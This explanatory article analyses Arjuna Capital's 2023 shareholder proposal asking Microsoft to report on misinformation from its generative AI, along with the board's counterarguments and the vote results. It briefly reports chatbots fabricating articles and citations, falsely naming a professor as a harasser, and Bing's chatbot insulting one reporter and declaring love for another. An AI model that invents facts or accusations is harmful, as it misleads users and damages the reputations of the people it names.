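# Microsoft's Board and the 2023 Shareholder Proposal for a Report on AI Misinformation

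## What Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report

In July 2023 Arjuna Capital, a Massachusetts investment firm, and several partners used a shareholder proposal to ask Microsoft's board for a yearly report on the false information that the company's generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) might produce or spread. The proposal concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine that February, using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's board advised shareholders to vote against the proposal, and they rejected it at the annual meeting on December 7, 2023.

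Neither Arjuna Capital nor Microsoft's board denied that AI software could mislead people. They disagreed over whether Microsoft's existing and promised reports gave shareholders the information they needed. The exact wording of the request therefore matters, as do the rules under which Arjuna made it.

### How a shareholder proposal works

Before each annual meeting, a US company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which lists every item up for a vote and the board's recommendation on each. Shareholders who do not attend can vote by proxy, which means authorizing someone else to cast their votes. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2023* (2023) names two directors for this role, Sandra Peterson and chief executive Satya Nadella. Anyone with a proposal in the proxy statement could reach every shareholder at Microsoft's expense.

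Arjuna Capital filed its proposal under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the text of the rule as it stood in 2023, required a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. These are tiny stakes in Microsoft, which had 7.4 billion shares outstanding.

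Several shareholders could file a proposal together, but each had to meet one of the ownership tests with their own holdings, according to the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), a staff guide to the rule. A shareholder could also act through a representative with signed authority for that particular proposal. No one could submit more than one proposal per meeting, and a proposal and its supporting argument together could not exceed 500 words.

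A company could leave a proposal out of its proxy statement on any of 13 grounds, for instance that it concerned ordinary business operations or that the company had already "substantially implemented" it. The company had to give the SEC its reasons and bore the burden of persuasion. Microsoft included Arjuna's proposal as number 13 on the ballot, which left shareholders to judge the board's main argument, that existing reports already met the request. The board made that argument in its statement in opposition, the reasons for voting no that follow a proposal in the proxy statement. The 500-word limit does not apply to these statements, and Microsoft's was much longer.

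The proposal was advisory, or "precatory" in legal terms. It asked the board to act but would not have bound it, even if it had won a majority vote. Filers have a legal reason to choose this form, because state law does not allow shareholders to bind the board on some subjects, while the SEC assumes that a request is proper unless the company shows otherwise.

Shareholders who file a proposal have 500 words to make their case, and they must write them before the board's reasons are published. They can still respond in an exempt solicitation, a letter that urges other shareholders how to vote without collecting their proxies. The main condition, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), is that the sender must not seek "the power to act as proxy" for another shareholder. A sender who owned more than $5 million of the company's stock had to file the letter with the SEC. Agency staff also accepted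 voluntary filings from smaller holders, the National Law Review reported. Arjuna Capital's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2023) was a voluntary filing that came out on November 7, two weeks after Microsoft mailed the proxy statement. It is the best guide to what Arjuna thought the board's answer had missed.

An investor like Arjuna could not do the same today. According to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), SEC staff announced in January 2026 that they would object to voluntary notices, which they considered "primarily a means to generate publicity". In September, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The public comment period closed on November 20. In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments against the change for use with members of Congress,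 McRitchie (2026) warned on December 1 that a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season.

### Who filed it

Microsoft's proxy statement attributed the proposal to "Arjuna Capital and a co-filer" and named no one else. The filers' own announcements give longer lists of its backers, though the lists do not quite match.

Open MIC's July 12 announcement, *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names four organizations, with Arjuna as the lead filer. The others were Open MIC itself, a nonprofit that runs shareholder campaigns at media and technology companies; Ekō, a campaign group whose members include shareholders; and Azzad Asset Management, an investment firm.

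Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem*, published on the day of the meeting, has the fullest list of the proposal's filers. Arjuna added two charitable foundations as co-filers, the Meyer Memorial Trust and the Marguerite Casey Foundation, and said it had filed on behalf of Krist Novoselic, the bassist and co-founder of Nirvana. The Marguerite Casey Foundation gives the same list on its website. Open MIC's role is a little unclear because Arjuna called it a partner in one paragraph and a co-filer in another.

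Novoselic presented the proposal in a video at the online meeting. GeekWire reported that he claimed to be a long-term Microsoft shareholder. In the video, he complained that Microsoft had rushed its generative AI to market for short-term profit, without adequate guardrails.

Euronews described Arjuna in 2021 as a Boston-based investment adviser that regularly presses companies for changes such as more data on pay equity. That year, Arjuna proposed that Microsoft report on how well its policies against workplace sexual harassment were working. The board opposed that proposal too, but it won 77.97 percent of the votes, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Touts $39.8B in Returns During Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2021).

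The vote did not bind Microsoft, and GeekWire noted that executives promised new data and an outside review but did not commit to everything in the proposal. In *Building a more inclusive workplace*, Microsoft said its board hired the law firm ArentFox Schiff to review its policies because of the proposal, and the company published the firm's findings in full. The findings ran to 50 pages, GeekWire reported, and Microsoft pledged to report on the subject annually from then on. Arjuna thus had recent evidence that an advisory vote could lead Microsoft's board to produce a report, at least when the proposal won more than three-quarters of the votes.

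### The four parts of the request

In 2023 the filers asked the board to publish a report within one year of the annual meeting, so by early December 2024, and to update it every year. Microsoft could keep the cost reasonable and leave out proprietary or legally privileged material. The report was to assess:

- the risks to Microsoft's own operations and finances
- the risks to public welfare
- the steps, "if any", that Microsoft planned to take to remedy the harms
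- the effectiveness of those steps

The proposal concerned risks arising from Microsoft's "role in facilitating misinformation and disinformation disseminated or generated via artificial intelligence". The filers did not define misinformation or disinformation, but in the usual sense misinformation is false information in general, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. A chatbot that invents a newspaper article in reply to an honest question has produced misinformation, while a propagandist who gets the same chatbot to write a hundred fake articles is making disinformation. A more accurate chatbot would help the honest user but might do little to stop the propagandist. On a natural reading, "disseminated or generated" also covers AI-made fakes from outside Microsoft's own systems that reach people through, say, Bing's search results.

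Arjuna Capital argued that public welfare matters to diversified investors because they own shares across the whole economy. If one company's product damages elections or public trust, and the economy suffers, these investors lose money on the rest of their portfolios. This argument is reasonable for a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies, but much weaker for someone who owns only Microsoft. Arjuna also didn't estimate how much misinformation costs the economy, though it could fairly have answered that the report was supposed to help supply that estimate.

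The filers' wording on remedies changed between the resolution and Arjuna's November letter. In the resolution, they asked how Microsoft would "remediate those harms", which suggests repairing damage already done. In the letter, Arjuna instead asked for steps to mitigate risks, which means making damage less likely or less severe. A report that covered only filters to keep a chatbot from inventing crimes might satisfy the letter on this point but fall short of the resolution, because it would leave out remedies such as correcting the record for people the chatbot had already accused.

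Effectiveness is the part that a company could most easily leave out without anyone noticing. Suppose a company whose chatbot answers questions about voting publishes an accurate report on election misinformation. The report describes a filter that catches questions about polling places and refers users to official websites, a team of testers who try to trick the chatbot, and a form for reporting errors. A shareholder who reads it still doesn't know whether the chatbot sends one voter in ten or one in ten thousand to the wrong place, whether the filter made any difference, or what the company could lose in a lawsuit.

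Now suppose the company adds some numbers. In tests, its system answered 8 percent of questions about polling places wrongly before the filter and 3 percent afterwards. Users asked two million such questions before the last election, so if the tests were representative, about 60,000 answers were wrong even with the filter. The company also estimates its legal costs if some of those users bring claims. This version of the report covers, at least roughly, all four parts of the resolution, whereas the first covered only safeguards. Arjuna expected Microsoft's promised report on AI governance to resemble the first version and to repeat earlier reports that "simply outline the Company's general AI policies and practices".

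### The supporting case

The filers began their argument by referring to generative AI "as exemplified by Microsoft's ChatGPT", but OpenAI made ChatGPT. Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and had put the technology into Bing and other products. The filers knew the difference, since their next paragraph called OpenAI the company that developed ChatGPT "along with Microsoft". Open MIC's *Shareholders Demand Transparency from Microsoft on Material Risks of AI-Powered Disinformation*, from the week of the vote, credits OpenAI alone. Findings about ChatGPT therefore count against Microsoft only so far as Microsoft's own products had the same faults.

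Several of the exhibits were about ChatGPT or the underlying models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "particularly worried that these models could be used for large-scale disinformation". The Washington Post had described users' examples of ChatGPT inventing facts and citations, and The Guardian had complained that it made up Guardian articles. The filers also cited tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, as finding that the technology could be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation widely. Such tests can show that a chatbot will write falsehoods on request, but they can't establish that last claim, because how far the falsehoods spread depends on the people who use the chatbot and the platforms where they post.

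The most direct evidence was Microsoft's own warning to Bing users that they might see responses that "sound convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate". The warning showed that the company knew of the problem, but not how common the errors were. Arjuna Capital's November letter said Washington Post reporters had found about 10 percent of Bing's AI answers inadequate or inaccurate. The rest of the letter's list of incidents is more mixed. Only half of the ten items mention a Microsoft product, and two of those are about Bing's chatbot insulting one reporter and declaring its love for another, which was embarrassing but not obviously misinformation.

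The request had some urgency because the United States would elect a president and a new Congress in 2024, and Open MIC counted more than 50 elections worldwide. Open MIC described three ways generative AI could do harm: by making false content quicker and easier to produce, by helping advertisers aim it at chosen audiences, and by making voters so suspicious that they distrust even true information. That distrust could arise even if no fake changed a result. The filers also cited the consultancy Eurasia Group, which had ranked generative AI third among the world's political risks for 2023.

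The most concrete danger to Microsoft's finances was legal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. If a user of a web forum falsely calls a neighbor a thief, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not the forum. When a chatbot makes the accusation, the company's own software has written it, and the filers reported that many legal experts doubted Section 230 would apply. They quoted Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write the law, as saying that it was not there to protect companies "from the consequences of their own actions and products".

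Without the shield, a company would face ordinary defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. Experts were still debating how that law applied to machine-written text. Arjuna cited a law professor whose name had wrongly appeared on an AI-generated list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone. The filers claimed only that the shield "may not apply", which seems about right. Losing it would expose Microsoft to lawsuits, but plaintiffs would still have to win them. The filers added that data protection authorities in Europe and Canada were already investigating ChatGPT, although these authorities deal mainly with personal data and only indirectly with falsehood.

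Finally, the filers noted that Microsoft had closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, and that employees worried no dedicated group remained to tie the company's AI principles to product design. The board replied that the closure had affected seven people and that nearly 350 others worked on responsible AI at least part of the time.

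## The board's argument against the report, premise by premise

Microsoft's board did not claim that AI-generated falsehoods were harmless or rare. In its statement in opposition, it argued that other reports already covered the ground. Without the supporting detail, the argument goes like this:

1. Microsoft has a "longstanding and effective" program against misinformation and disinformation.
2. It already publishes several reports on that program.
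3. It has promised an annual report on how it governs AI, due before June 2024, which will cover false information made by AI.
4. Another report is therefore unnecessary.

The conclusion follows only if the reports in the second and third premises contain what Arjuna asked for. Microsoft's board claimed only that shareholders didn't need a new report to learn about "our approach to managing the risks". Arjuna also wanted an assessment of the risks and a judgment on whether the approach worked, so most of its request would go unanswered even if everything in the board's statement were true.

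The first premise matters less than its position suggests, because if existing reports already answered the request, a new one would be redundant even if Microsoft's program were poor. Still, a shareholder who believed that Microsoft had the problem under control would have little reason to ask for another report.

### Was the program effective?

Most of the board's evidence here concerns foreign propaganda. It cited Democracy Forward, a Microsoft initiative that works to protect political campaigns from hacking and elections from disinformation. It also cited the July 2022 purchase of Miburo Solutions, which specialized in detecting foreign influence campaigns. Miburo gave Microsoft an in-house research team, according to *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), Microsoft's report under an EU code for the first half of 2023. Microsoft uses such intelligence to decide when to lower dubious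 websites in Bing's search results, so the work is relevant to falsehoods that Bing might spread, but it does much less for someone who asks the chatbot an honest question and gets an invented answer.

The board's other main example was content credentials, a kind of tamper-evident label for AI-generated images. When Bing Image Creator or Microsoft Designer makes an image, the software attaches a cryptographically signed record of the AI system that made it. Anyone with a program that reads these labels can check where the image came from and whether someone has altered it since. Microsoft (2023) promised in July to do this automatically, as one of 14 voluntary commitments on AI, and expected to finish the engineering by the end of the year, so the work the board cited in October was probably still in progress. Credentials are useful to people who look for them, such as picture editors, but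 a propagandist can remove them by taking a screenshot, and they don't cover a chatbot's text.

The board's use of "longstanding" is fair, since Microsoft had reported under the first version of the EU code in 2019, although Bing's chatbot was only eight months old. The board supported "effective" with a list of activities but gave no results.

Arjuna Capital replied in its letter of November 7 that Microsoft had been hasty, releasing the chatbot after only six months of testing despite warnings from ethicists and its own employees. The six months fit Microsoft's account, in which it began studying OpenAI's GPT-4 model in late summer 2022 and launched the chatbot the following February. Neither side said how long would have been enough. Arjuna also cited university researchers who had found that AI companies' guardrails were weaker than developers seemed to believe. That finding is a reason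 to doubt the word "effective", but it doesn't show how often Bing's guardrails failed.

The letter's list of ten incidents was Arjuna's best chance to show such failures, but the list is weak. Five of the items name no Microsoft product. They include a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market, and synthetic voices that callers used to report false bomb threats. A sixth is about ChatGPT promoting conspiracy theories, and one of the three sources cited for it is a study of Google's chatbot, Bard. Of the other four, two are about the Bing chatbot's outbursts at reporters, and one is about deepfake pornography that spread through Google's and Microsoft's search engines.

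The one solid piece of evidence left is the Washington Post's check of Bing's answers. That isn't much, but it is a measurement, and the board produced none to support its own side. The check also suggests that Microsoft could have published an error rate, since a few reporters had worked out a rough one by asking Bing questions and checking its answers.

### What the existing reports contained

The board relied on four sets of documents for its second premise. One was the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's annual review of cyber threats, though the board didn't say what it contained about AI. The others were a white paper on Bing and the reports Microsoft files under the European and Australian disinformation codes. Both codes were voluntary, so when the board called these reports "required", it could only mean that Microsoft had to file them because it had chosen to sign.

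The white paper is the best guide to how Microsoft tried to keep the chatbot accurate. The board cited the May 2023 edition. The April edition, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), describes a three-step method: identify possible harms, measure how often they occur, and reduce them.

One of the harms is the "ungrounded" answer, which makes statements that Bing's search results or other inputs don't support. Bing searched the web, gave the top results to the AI model with the user's question, and instructed the model to base its answer on them. In early tests, Microsoft found that ungrounded answers might be more common when users asked for calculations, financial data, exact dates or prices, but it didn't say how common. A grounded answer can still be false if the web page supporting it is false.

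Microsoft went into more detail about how it measured harmful content:

- Its experts wrote templates for conversations that could go wrong.
- An AI system played the part of a user and held simulated conversations with Bing based on the templates.
- GPT-4 labeled the conversations, using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those for human linguists and refined until the model's labels largely agreed with people's.
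- From the labels, Microsoft calculated a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft had also developed a metric for ungrounded answers, but it published none of the scores in the paper. This is awkward for the board because Microsoft already had a way to judge at least some of its safeguards and was, to some extent, already collecting the results Arjuna was asking for.

The EU report has far more numbers. The code's reporting template included 42 quantitative indicators, according to the European Commission, and Microsoft supplied figures for LinkedIn, its advertising network and Bing. In the first half of 2023, LinkedIn removed 24,205 pieces of content in the EU as misinformation. The users who posted them appealed 118 of the removals and won 12. Bing adjusted its results for 7.167 million chatbot queries worldwide to keep users away from misleading material. Microsoft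 calls these adjustments "defensive search interventions".

Arjuna's main reply to the board was that reports like this one simply outlined Microsoft's commitments to ethical standards and frameworks. That is wrong about the EU report, but its numbers are mostly counts of Microsoft's actions, and it is hard to tell from them how well those actions worked. Microsoft gave no total for chatbot queries alongside the 7.167 million, so a reader can't tell whether Bing stepped in on one query in ten or one in a thousand. Microsoft also didn't estimate how many false answers got through. If the count doubled in the next report, the cause could be better detection by Bing, more activity by propagandists, or more people using the chatbot.

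A large count can mean little. For example, Microsoft stopped about 1.57 million ad displays in the European Economic Area under its disinformation policies, but their estimated value was less than €5,000.

The EU template did include a field for evidence of effectiveness, such as a reduction in the amount of disinformation on a service or in the number of times people viewed it. Microsoft left LinkedIn's boxes blank and said it was still exploring ways to report on this. It considered the field irrelevant to Bing, where users can't share posts with each other, and said elsewhere that it couldn't give before-and-after data for Bing because its interventions were preventive. The point about prevention is partly reasonable, since no one can count the people a search engine didn't mislead, but Microsoft could still have tested the chatbot with and without a safeguard. The European Commission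 thought the platforms' September reports were generally better than their previous ones but wanted more "complete and meaningful data".

The table sets the Bing paper and the EU report against the four parts of the resolution.

| What Arjuna asked for | Microsoft's Bing paper, April 2023 | Microsoft's EU report, September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to operations and finances | Not covered | No chapter on them |
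| Risks to public welfare | Names ungrounded and inaccurate answers as harms, without rates | Names cheap, convincing fakes as a danger, without estimating likelihood or damage |
| Steps to remedy harms | Detailed, mostly about prevention | Detailed, including removals and appeals on LinkedIn |
| Effectiveness of the steps | Explains how Microsoft measured harmful content, without results | Counts interventions and removals, but not the falsehoods that remained |

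The board's case is strong only in the third row. For the first row, it could at least have cited the risk factors in Microsoft's annual SEC filing. The proxy statement mentions them in a general note near the front, but the board did not use them in its argument against Arjuna.

The Australian reports add little. Microsoft's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2023) presents them as annual reports under a code that began in February 2021. They include metrics, such as the 45,100 queries related to Ukraine on which Bing intervened in 2022, according to iTnews' *Twitter defends its handling of disinformation in Australia*. But Microsoft didn't launch the chatbot until February 2023, so figures for 2022 don't cover it. In a review of a later round of reports, the Australian media regulator, ACMA (2024), named Google, TikTok and Meta, but not Microsoft, as companies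 that had acted on its feedback by reporting on how they dealt with AI.

Microsoft published its European reports more often than Arjuna had requested. Arjuna wanted annual updates, and Microsoft published two EU reports in 2023, in February and September. It has continued reporting under the code's successor, and Microsoft's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) covers Bing for the second half of 2025.

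### The report promised for 2024

No shareholder could check the third premise in December 2023, because the report didn't exist yet. All they had was the promise.

Microsoft's promise to publish an annual report dates from July 2023, when the White House persuaded leading AI companies to accept a set of voluntary commitments. According to its *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed all of them and "independently" added several others. The annual report was one of the additions. Microsoft introduced the first edition in May 2024 with the post *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, which called the report a step beyond what Microsoft and other companies had agreed with the White House. The board told shareholders that Microsoft had "committed to the United States Government" to publish the report, which makes a voluntary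 pledge sound firmer than it was.

In July, Microsoft promised a yearly public report on its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" on responsible AI, which would cover its governance systems and include case studies. The July text doesn't mention misinformation in connection with the report. In October, the board told shareholders that the report would include "key information" on how Microsoft mitigated the risks of misinformation and disinformation in its own products, through its partnership with OpenAI, and through tools for other people to use. Shareholders now had a written promise on the subject they cared about, though it was again a promise to describe an approach.

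Arjuna predicted that the new report would repeat the old ones. The July text partly supports that prediction, because a company can write about governance systems and case studies without publishing any results. But the word "performance" could reasonably have led a shareholder to expect some.

I think the best argument for the board's position is the schedule. Microsoft's report was due about six months before Arjuna's deadline, so a shareholder could sensibly have voted no in 2023, read Microsoft's report when it came out, and voted yes the next year if they found it disappointing. But this is an argument for waiting, and the board had called Arjuna's report unnecessary.

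### The staffing figures

The last part of the statement in opposition answers the filers' separate complaint about the Ethics and Society team. The board was concerned that readers would take the team's closure to mean Microsoft had cut back on responsible AI in general. The board counted nearly 350 people working on the subject, 129 of them full time. The other 220 or so worked on it as a core part of jobs in areas such as policy, engineering, research and sales.

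These figures are good evidence that Microsoft had not abandoned the field, but weaker evidence of growth. The board said the number had risen since 2017 but gave no earlier figure, so shareholders couldn't tell how fast it had grown or whether it had dipped around the time of the closure. The board also didn't say how many of the 350 worked on false information, or whether any of them could delay a product they thought unready.

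The board's figure of seven people affected by the closure understates the size of the team that Microsoft broke up. By the board's own account, Microsoft first moved some of the team's members into its user research and design teams and then wound down "the remainder". The figure counts only the seven who were left at the end.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the team's closure by writing that a single team or discipline "was not going to meet our objectives", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail* describes the closure as part of the company's plan to lay off 10,000 employees. Both accounts could be true, since a company that needs savings may well first cut a team whose work it thinks others can do.

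The filers' complaint was narrower than the one the board answered. They worried about the link between Microsoft's AI principles and product design, and a headcount can't show whether that link exists. The transfers are more relevant. Ethics specialists who sit with the designers might influence a product more than a separate team could, or they might be outnumbered by colleagues with deadlines. An example of a product that changed because of the specialists' work would have supported the board's case, but the board gave none. Arjuna did not raise the closure again in its November letter.

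### Safeguards and risk

The underlying disagreement was whether describing safeguards amounts to assessing risk. A description has some value. An investor who knows that Microsoft tests its chatbot, links its answers to sources and suspends abusive users has some reason to expect fewer disasters than at a company that does none of this. Error rates can also mislead, because they depend heavily on which questions the testers ask, and a company that tests harder will tend to find more errors. The board could have made these arguments but didn't.

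Still, a risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a list of safeguards contains neither estimate. Microsoft's own engineering process also treats measuring harms and mitigating them as separate steps. In the July commitments, Microsoft explained that under its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook, teams identify potential harms, "measure their propensity to occur", and build mitigations. The reports that the board cited contain plenty about identifying harms and building mitigations, but much of what Arjuna wanted was the results of the measurements.

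## The December 2023 vote and how to read it

Shareholders had cast most of their votes before the December 7 meeting, in effect deciding the matter before anyone spoke. Soon after the last presentation, Microsoft's corporate secretary, Keith Dolliver, announced that all nine shareholder proposals had failed. The speeches are still useful because Arjuna's side and Microsoft each had to condense a long written case into a few sentences.

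### What the two sides said

Krist Novoselic spoke last of the nine presenters, according to Microsoft's transcript (2023). He asked what would happen in 2024 if people used Microsoft's technology to manipulate elections around the world. He also repeated the filers' warning about Section 230 and lawsuits.

Two of Novoselic's claims went too far. He described Bing as "found to produce inaccurate answers 10% of the time", but Arjuna's letter a month earlier had said "inadequate or inaccurate", and an answer can be inadequate without being false. He also dismissed Microsoft's reports as "principles and platitudes" that outlined no concrete actions, but the EU report lists many. A complaint about effectiveness would have been stronger, but he didn't make one. In his summary, the filers wanted Microsoft to evaluate the risks and report on its plans to mitigate them.

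Dolliver replied to all nine proposals together. He said Microsoft was already providing "much of the information that a number of these proposals request", which is more modest than the board's claim that Arjuna's report was unnecessary. On misinformation, he pointed to the EU code and to Microsoft's existing and upcoming voluntary reports.

In a question session after the polls had closed, a shareholder named Carolyn asked what safeguards protected against misuse of AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had followed six principles for six years and had turned them into policies, tools and training for engineers. He said staff review each product before release, including its training data and filters. He called the result "an entire AI safety architecture that goes with each of our applications".

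Smith also said Microsoft was working with governments on new laws. He argued that in most markets the public wants to rely on a legal framework with common standards for every business, as well as on responsible companies.

GeekWire presented this as Microsoft's answer to Novoselic, but Smith mentioned neither misinformation nor the proposed report. Like the board, he described safeguards but not their results. His point about the law seems to support the proposal, because if the public shouldn't have to rely on a company's own sense of responsibility, it is hard to see why shareholders should. Smith could have answered that a law would bind Microsoft's competitors too, whereas Arjuna's report would have exposed only Microsoft's failures.

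### The count

Microsoft published the certified result the next day in Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing that US companies use to tell the SEC about important events. The filing misprints the date of the meeting as December 7, 2022. The votes on Arjuna's proposal were:

- 1,075,050,578 for
- 4,003,579,250 against
- 71,246,186 abstentions
- 1,191,099,632 broker non-votes

A broker non-vote is a share held through a broker whose client gave no voting instructions. Brokers can vote these shares on routine items, such as approving the auditor, and Microsoft recorded no broker non-votes on that item. They can't vote them on a contested proposal like Arjuna's, where the shares count as neither for nor against.

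There are three reasonable ways to turn the count into a percentage:

| Votes for, as a share of | Total | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for and against | 5,078,629,828 | 21.2% |
| Votes for and against, plus abstentions | 5,149,876,014 | 20.9% |
| All shares entitled to vote | 7,429,030,596 | 14.5% |

Microsoft used the first method, which best measures opinion among shareholders who took a side. It reported 21.16 percent, although the exact figure is closer to 21.17, apparently because it cuts off extra digits instead of rounding. Including abstentions hardly changes the percentage.

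The 14.5 percent figure is a poor measure of support because it counts unvoted shares as opposition. About 31 percent of Microsoft's shares were either broker non-votes or absent. Still, the votes against came to 53.9 percent of all shares, so the proposal would have lost even if every other share had been voted in favor.

### The rest of the ballot

The board opposed all nine shareholder proposals, and support for them varied enormously.

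| Subject of the proposal | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 33.57% |
| Tax transparency | 21.25% |
| AI misinformation and disinformation | 21.16% |
| Risks of weapons development | 15.19% |
| Climate risks to retirement plan beneficiaries | 8.89% |
| Political spending reports by outside groups | 5.37% |
| Government takedown requests | 1.78% |
| Gender-based pay and benefit gaps | 1.01% |
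| Omission of ideology from the equal opportunity policy | 0.81% |

Arjuna's proposal came third, only 12 million votes behind the one on tax. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension had filed the tax proposal with five co-filers, including Nordea Asset Management and two British public pension funds. Arjuna's group was much smaller, and its subject was newer.

The human rights proposal, which concerned Microsoft's plans for data centers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, did far better than either. Its lead filer was Ekō, one of Arjuna's partners. The result shows that a proposal for a critical report could get a third of the votes despite the board's opposition, even at a meeting where no shareholder proposal passed.

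### A defeat or a good start?

Shareholders sided with the board by nearly four to one, but it is hard to tell how many accepted its reasoning. Some may have thought the existing reports were enough, while others may have wanted to see the report Microsoft had promised for 2024 before asking for another.

Others defer to boards out of habit. Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote. Its *Proxy Paper* (2024) for Microsoft's next annual meeting explains that it trusts directors by default because they usually know more about the company than shareholders do. Glass Lewis nevertheless backed Arjuna's proposal that year.

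The filers saw the 21 percent vote as encouraging. Open MIC quoted Responsible Investor, a trade publication, as calling the result "impressive" for a first-time proposal. Open MIC added that votes as low as 10 percent often push a company's leaders to address an issue, but gave no evidence for this. Arjuna's earlier success with Microsoft, on sexual harassment, came after a vote of almost 78 percent.

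It is hard to say whether the Microsoft result was "impressive" because proposals about AI were so new that there was little to compare it with. Ervine (2024), in *SEC Staff Unable to Concur with No Action Requests*, noted that several outlets had described six AI transparency proposals from late 2023 as the first of their kind. One possible comparison is with Arjuna's own record. According to Glass Lewis, eight Arjuna proposals went to a vote in the first half of 2023 and won 16.4 percent on average, so the Microsoft result was better than usual for Arjuna.

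The Microsoft vote looked less remarkable by the end of February 2024, when a proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI won 37.5 percent of the vote, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*. Apple's board had also opposed its proposal. The Apple proposal was less specific, and investors may have found it easier to support a general account of how a company uses AI than an assessment of the harm its products do.

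Some large public investors sided with Arjuna. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* lists Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and CalSTRS, a California public pension fund.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, said in its published reasons that it would consider supporting a well-founded proposal where a company's disclosure "does not meet our needs as a financial investor". That is close to a direct rejection of the board's argument, but the fund gave the same standard explanation for backing the tax and human rights proposals, and it didn't say what it found missing on AI.

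Still, the fund doesn't support every request for more information. It backed only 34 percent of the 421 sustainability proposals it voted on in 2023, according to *Norges Bank Investment Management Reports on Stewardship Activities* (Morrison, 2024). Its most common reason for voting no was that a proposal was too prescriptive, and the next was that the company was already doing enough, which is roughly what Microsoft's board had argued. At Microsoft the fund opposed six of the nine shareholder proposals, and the three it supported won the most votes.

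Glass Lewis put Vanguard's stake at 9.06 percent and BlackRock's at 7.45 percent in November 2024. If their stakes were similar a year earlier, the two firms together held about 1.2 billion shares, more than the entire vote for Arjuna's proposal, so they can't both have voted all their shares for it. One or two firms this large could change the total substantially by voting differently, which is a reason not to treat 21 percent as the share of individual investors who were worried about AI.

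### The votes at Meta and Alphabet

Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō took similar proposals to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2024. Both companies urged shareholders to vote no, and both proposals failed. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) give the official counts, and Open MIC provides the estimates for independent shareholders.

| | Meta, May 29, 2024 | Alphabet, June 7, 2024 |
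| --- | --- | --- |
| For | 838,763,123 | 2,222,509,279 |
| Against | 4,175,425,461 | 10,395,758,258 |
| Official support | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| Estimated independent support | 53.6% | 45.7% |

The gaps are so large because both companies have two classes of voting shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares, held mostly by insiders, carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5 percent of Meta's stock but controlled about 61 percent of the votes, according to ESG Investor, so no proposal could pass without his support.

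Neither company reports how each class voted. A separate proposal in 2024 asked Meta to start doing so, and it failed as well. Outsiders have to estimate, and for Meta the method is simple:

1. Start with the 4,175,425,461 votes against.
2. Assume that every Class B vote at the meeting was a no, and subtract all 3,448,102,660 of them. This leaves 727,322,801 votes against.
3. Divide the votes for by the votes that remain: 838,763,123 ÷ (838,763,123 + 727,322,801) = 53.6 percent.

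At most 53.6 percent of Class A votes supported the proposal. This figure assumes that all Class B votes were against it. If any Class B holders voted yes or abstained, more of the no votes came from Class A, and support there was lower. The assumption is probably close to the truth. The Class B votes at the meeting made up about 61 percent of all Meta's voting power, so nearly all of them must have been Zuckerberg's, and he sat on the board that opposed the proposal. A later Open MIC release, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), gives 56.3 percent for Meta, which looks like 53.6 with the last two digits swapped.

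The Alphabet estimate is harder to check because the company's filing doesn't include the number of Class B votes present. To get from 17.6 to 45.7 percent, Open MIC must have attributed about 7.8 billion no votes, or three-quarters of the total no votes, to insiders.

Such estimates depend heavily on whose votes the analyst removes. A 2024 proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31 percent officially and 81 percent by Open MIC's estimate, which left out the founders and a small group of other insiders. A proposal for the same change won 31 percent again in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which excluded all Class B shares, put that year's support at 96 percent. The different methods probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates, though shareholders may also have changed their minds a little in two years.

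The percentages from Meta and Alphabet can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 21.2 percent. In the official figures, Microsoft's shareholders appear the most supportive of the three, but only because insiders outvoted everyone else at Meta and Alphabet. Microsoft has one class of shares with one vote each, and Glass Lewis put insiders' holdings at 0.00 percent, so its official result is already close to a count of independent shareholders.

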